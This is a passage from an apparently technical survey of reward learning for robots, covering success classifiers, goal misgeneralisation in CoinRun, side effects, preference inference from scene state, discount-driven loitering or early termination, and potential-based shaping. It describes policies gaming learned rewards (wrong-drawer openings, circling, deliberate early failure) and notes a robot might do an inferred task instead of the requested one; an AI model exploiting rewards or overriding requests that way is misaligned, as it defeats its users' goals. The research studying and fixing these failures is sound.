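In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this idea on a related problem, using a person's corrections to learn what a robot arm should avoid. When a person drags the arm away from a laptop, this also changes the arm's posture and its distance from everything else on the table. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but the arm needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models learned this from corrections to the arm.

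The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, so that only the laptop's position could explain the correction. One model learned nearly the right preference. Two others marked too wide an area as forbidden, and the fourth, an older method, never linked the preference to the laptop. The successful model was given the arm's position relative to each object as an input, so the right counterexample may not be enough if the network can't easily represent the difference. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how ordinary users would make them.

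Someone still has to notice which features coincide in the examples. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that automates part of this. It estimates which features the demonstrations leave underspecified and requests new demonstrations that target them. In simulations of a robot arm carrying a coffee cup across a cluttered table, these requests improved the learned reward. The method chooses from a predefined set of features, so it would not request demonstrations involving a lamp if no feature represented the lamp.

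Even a model trained on more than a million recordings can base its scores partly on irrelevant features. In the stacking task of *CriticHack*, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, regardless of which cube it was. This helps explain the rise in decoy stacking described earlier, which occurred when a near-red decoy was in that position. On the drawer task, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer when the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper one.

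Task-specific labels did help. The researchers trained a separate success classifier on outcomes labelled by the simulator, and it scored wrong-drawer failures below the average attempt. A policy trained on this classifier succeeded more often without opening the wrong drawer any more often.

### The wrong goal from a correct reward

A policy can learn to follow an irrelevant feature even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

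They call this goal misgeneralisation. The behaviour can look the same as with mis-specification, but the rewards differ. With a mis-specified reward, the policy does the wrong thing and scores highly, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly. If a robot misbehaves in a new room, its user can check the classifier's output. A high score suggests that the fault is in the classifier, and a low score suggests that it is in the policy.

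When two features fit the training data equally well, which one the agent learns to follow depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had followed colour rather than shape. In CoinRun, the agent's value network, which predicts future reward, gave high values near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. C-learning and RCE use a classifier as their value network, so they could make the same kind of error.

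Counterexamples worked here too. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze agent needed more variety, and kept heading for the usual corner until the goal had appeared across quite a large region. These proportions don't carry over directly to small example sets, because 2% of 80 photographs is one or two images, which a network could memorise.

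Rare counterexamples have little influence on an agent that maximises its average return. If the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores it there loses at most 1% of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains agents on the situations with the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible policy. An agent that ignores the coin loses the whole reward in those levels, so they get much more weight. Agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often, though some still did. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by training further on the changed levels without any reward information.

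Minimax regret can't correct a bad classifier, because the program measures regret with the learned reward. If that reward is for the lamp, the policy that best pursues the lamp has the least regret.

### Hidden facts and side effects

A screw that is only finger-tight can look exactly like a fully tightened one. Suppose the robot needs 20 steps to make the screw finger-tight and 30 more to tighten it fully, and the classifier gives a single reward of 1 for that image. At γ = 0.99, stopping early is worth 0.82 and tightening fully is worth 0.61, so the policy that maximizes discounted reward leaves the screw loose. More photographs or counterexamples can't help, because the same image would appear under opposite labels. The classifier needs another input, such as the torque at the wrist. Alternatively, the robot could try to turn the screw again, and the classifier could classify the result.

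A final image also doesn't show the route taken to reach it, so every route that ends in that image earns the same final reward. Discounting then favours the shortest route, even if it breaks a vase just outside the picture. The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* give an idea of how often side effects accompany success. They counted an attempt as a success even if it opened both drawers. With training on Robometer, the share of attempts that succeeded but also opened the wrong drawer rose by 4.8 percentage points, nearly half of the total gain in success.

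Training on the simulator's true signal produced a smaller increase of 3.4 points, about a quarter of its gain. These differences are uncertain because the underlying figures have margins of error of about four points. Still, the true signal had no penalty for opening the other drawer either. If the final image shows the damage, labelled counterexamples can teach the classifier to reject it. Otherwise, the user needs a wider view, a record of the whole attempt or a separate penalty.

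### Reading preferences from the scene

Some of the missing information may already be in the scene. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been walking around it on purpose.

Suppose a careless person has a 50% chance of breaking the vase on each trip through the hallway, and a careful person has a 1% chance. After one trip, an intact vase is about twice as likely if the person is careful. After ten trips, it is more than 900 times as likely (0.99¹⁰ against 0.5¹⁰). If the vase is in a room that nobody enters, it stays intact either way, so we can't learn from it whether the person is careful.

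Shah and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. The person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, with weights θ. The program assumes that the person mostly chooses actions that lead to high reward. It then looks for the weights that make the observed state s₀ most likely, adding up all the histories that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).

Finally, the robot maximises a combination of the inferred reward and its own task reward. The researchers compared this approach in small grid worlds with two general penalties, one for every change to the scene and one for changes that make some states harder to reach. The table shows which methods produced the behaviour the user wanted.

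| Situation | Task reward only | Penalty on any change | Penalty on lost options | Inferred preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase on the robot's route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train on the route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, but no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, but the instruction omits it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase that the person never had to pass | No | Yes | Yes | No |

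In the last row, the robot broke the vase because the person's known route never went near it. When the program didn't know where the person had started, it considered other routes, some of which passed the vase, and the robot then avoided it.

Shah and colleagues apply their reasoning to the scene where the robot starts, but it could also apply to a success photograph if the user did the task there and the photograph includes the vase. A staged photograph, like the arm's success examples in the RCE experiments, is much less informative because it has no history from which to infer what somebody avoided.

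The grid-world version also needs hand-written features and a complete model of how the world behaves. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the features with learned ones and trained networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. In some cases, a simulated body could then reproduce a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single state. That state included joint speeds, which a photograph doesn't show. The method also still needs a simulator.

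The inference can also go wrong when the user didn't choose the state. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a room that is messy because its owner was too busy to clean it. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air, although they did nothing to put it there. They also warn that the robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one the user requested.

### Loitering and ending early

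Even a perfect set of examples doesn't determine how the program should reward success. With p as the reward and γ = 0.99, a policy can get more total reward by hovering near the coaster than by finishing the task, as with the frozen classifier.

With log p, the reward for VICE's ALL query, the problem is reversed. Failing immediately in a state with p = 0.01 gives a return of −4.6, while spending 20 more steps at p = 0.5 before finishing gives about −12.6. If failure ends the attempt, the policy gets a higher return by pushing the mug off the table immediately.

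Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied both problems in adversarial imitation in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. In their example, the demonstration goes from A to B, then to the goal. Another policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again, then to the goal. An ideal discriminator retrained on this policy outputs 1/2 for the step from A to B, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With −log(1 − c) as the reward, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

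More retraining doesn't remove the incentive. If the policy circles between A and B forever, half of its steps go from A to B, as in the demonstration. The score for that step therefore stays at 1/2, and circling earns about 35.

The same bias can make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one that copied demonstrations, because every step without falling earned a positive reward. On two simulated arm tasks where speed mattered, the positive reward made the policy fail completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Log-odds rewards can be negative, which encourages the policy to end episodes early at the start of training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes its behaviour from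 the expert's.

Their correction changes what happens after an attempt ends. Programs normally count all later rewards as 0. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) adds an **absorbing state**, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. The return from the last step T becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing)/(1 − γ).

In the example with A and B, a policy that circles forever never enters the absorbing state. That state therefore appears only in the demonstrations and gets a high score. Even a score of 1/2 would make the absorbing state worth about 69, twice as much as circling. With this correction, DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations on the arm tasks. The program learns the later rewards by bootstrapping, because using the formula directly was much less stable.

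DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending, so a mug on the floor and a mug on the coaster lead to the same later reward. Retraining limits the damage because, if the policy ends its attempts too early, the absorbing state becomes more common in its data than in the demonstrations, and that state's score falls. A frozen classifier can't make this correction. It is safer to keep giving the reward for the actual final state, as if the robot stayed there forever. The table applies this to the mug.

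| Behaviour | p, stops at the end | p, keeps paying | log p, stops at the end | log p, keeps paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hover forever at p = 0.6 | 60 | 60 | −51 | −51 |
| Finish at once (p = 1) | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Spend 20 steps at p = 0.5, then finish | 9.9 | 91 | −12.6 | −12.6 |
| Fail at once at p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | −4.6 | −461 |

With continued payment, finishing at once is best under both rewards and a slow success beats an immediate failure. No new examples are necessary.

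Changing how the reward is given doesn't help if the classifier ends attempts at the wrong moment. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt when the success score exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, *CriticHack* found that this rule ended 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Training with the recipe raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points. The appropriate fix for this error is to add wrong-drawer counterexamples.

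### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Rewards for progress can also encourage circling. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards its goal and paid no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping avoids this. With the progress score of a state written as its potential, Φ(s), the reward added for a step from s to s′ is

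F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, goes through the proof. The best Q-function satisfies Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the best action doesn't change.

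Over an attempt of N steps, the added rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the final potential depends on where the attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

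The solution is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an attempt ends, including when the attempt runs out of time. The same state keeps its usual potential when an attempt passes through it. Dropping only the last shaping reward isn't enough, because the states just before the two endings could have equally misleading potentials.

A learned distance can serve as the potential, with Φ(s) = −d(s, g). Each step then adds

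F = d(s, g) − γd(s′, g).

At γ = 0.99, moving from a distance of 40 to 37 earns 3.37, while staying at 40 earns 0.4. If the final potential is 0, the discounted total from a distance of 40 is always 40, whether the robot goes straight to the goal, circles first or stands still forever. A loop may earn some reward, but it also delays later rewards, and discounting reduces their value by exactly the amount the loop earned. The shaping therefore guides the search without defining a goal, so success needs a separate reward from a classifier or a person.

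This protects the policy from errors in the distance. In the earlier example of two routes, a policy that minimises a distance learned only from successful runs takes the risky one. If the reward is instead 1 for reaching the goal and the distance is used only as a potential, the risky route is worth 0.098 and the safe route 0.970 before shaping. Shaping adds the same amount to both, so the safe route remains the better choice. Grześ notes that the analysis also covers potentials that change during training, so the distance network can keep learning.

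The reward that Ghasemipour and colleagues use, d(s, g) − d(s′, g), looks almost identical but lacks the γ. With discounting, its total over an endless attempt is

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …),

where dₜ is the distance after t steps. Maximising this means minimising the discounted sum of distances, as in dynamical distance learning. This reward can therefore define a goal without a separate success signal, but errors in the distance can change which policy is best.

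The size of the potential matters in practice, although the theorem holds for any size. If the goal is 40 steps away, a success reward of 1 is discounted to 0.67, while a 2% error in a shaping total of 40 is 0.8. Errors in the Q-function could therefore hide the success reward. Multiplying the distance by 0.01 reduces the shaping total to 0.4 and a 2% error to 0.008.
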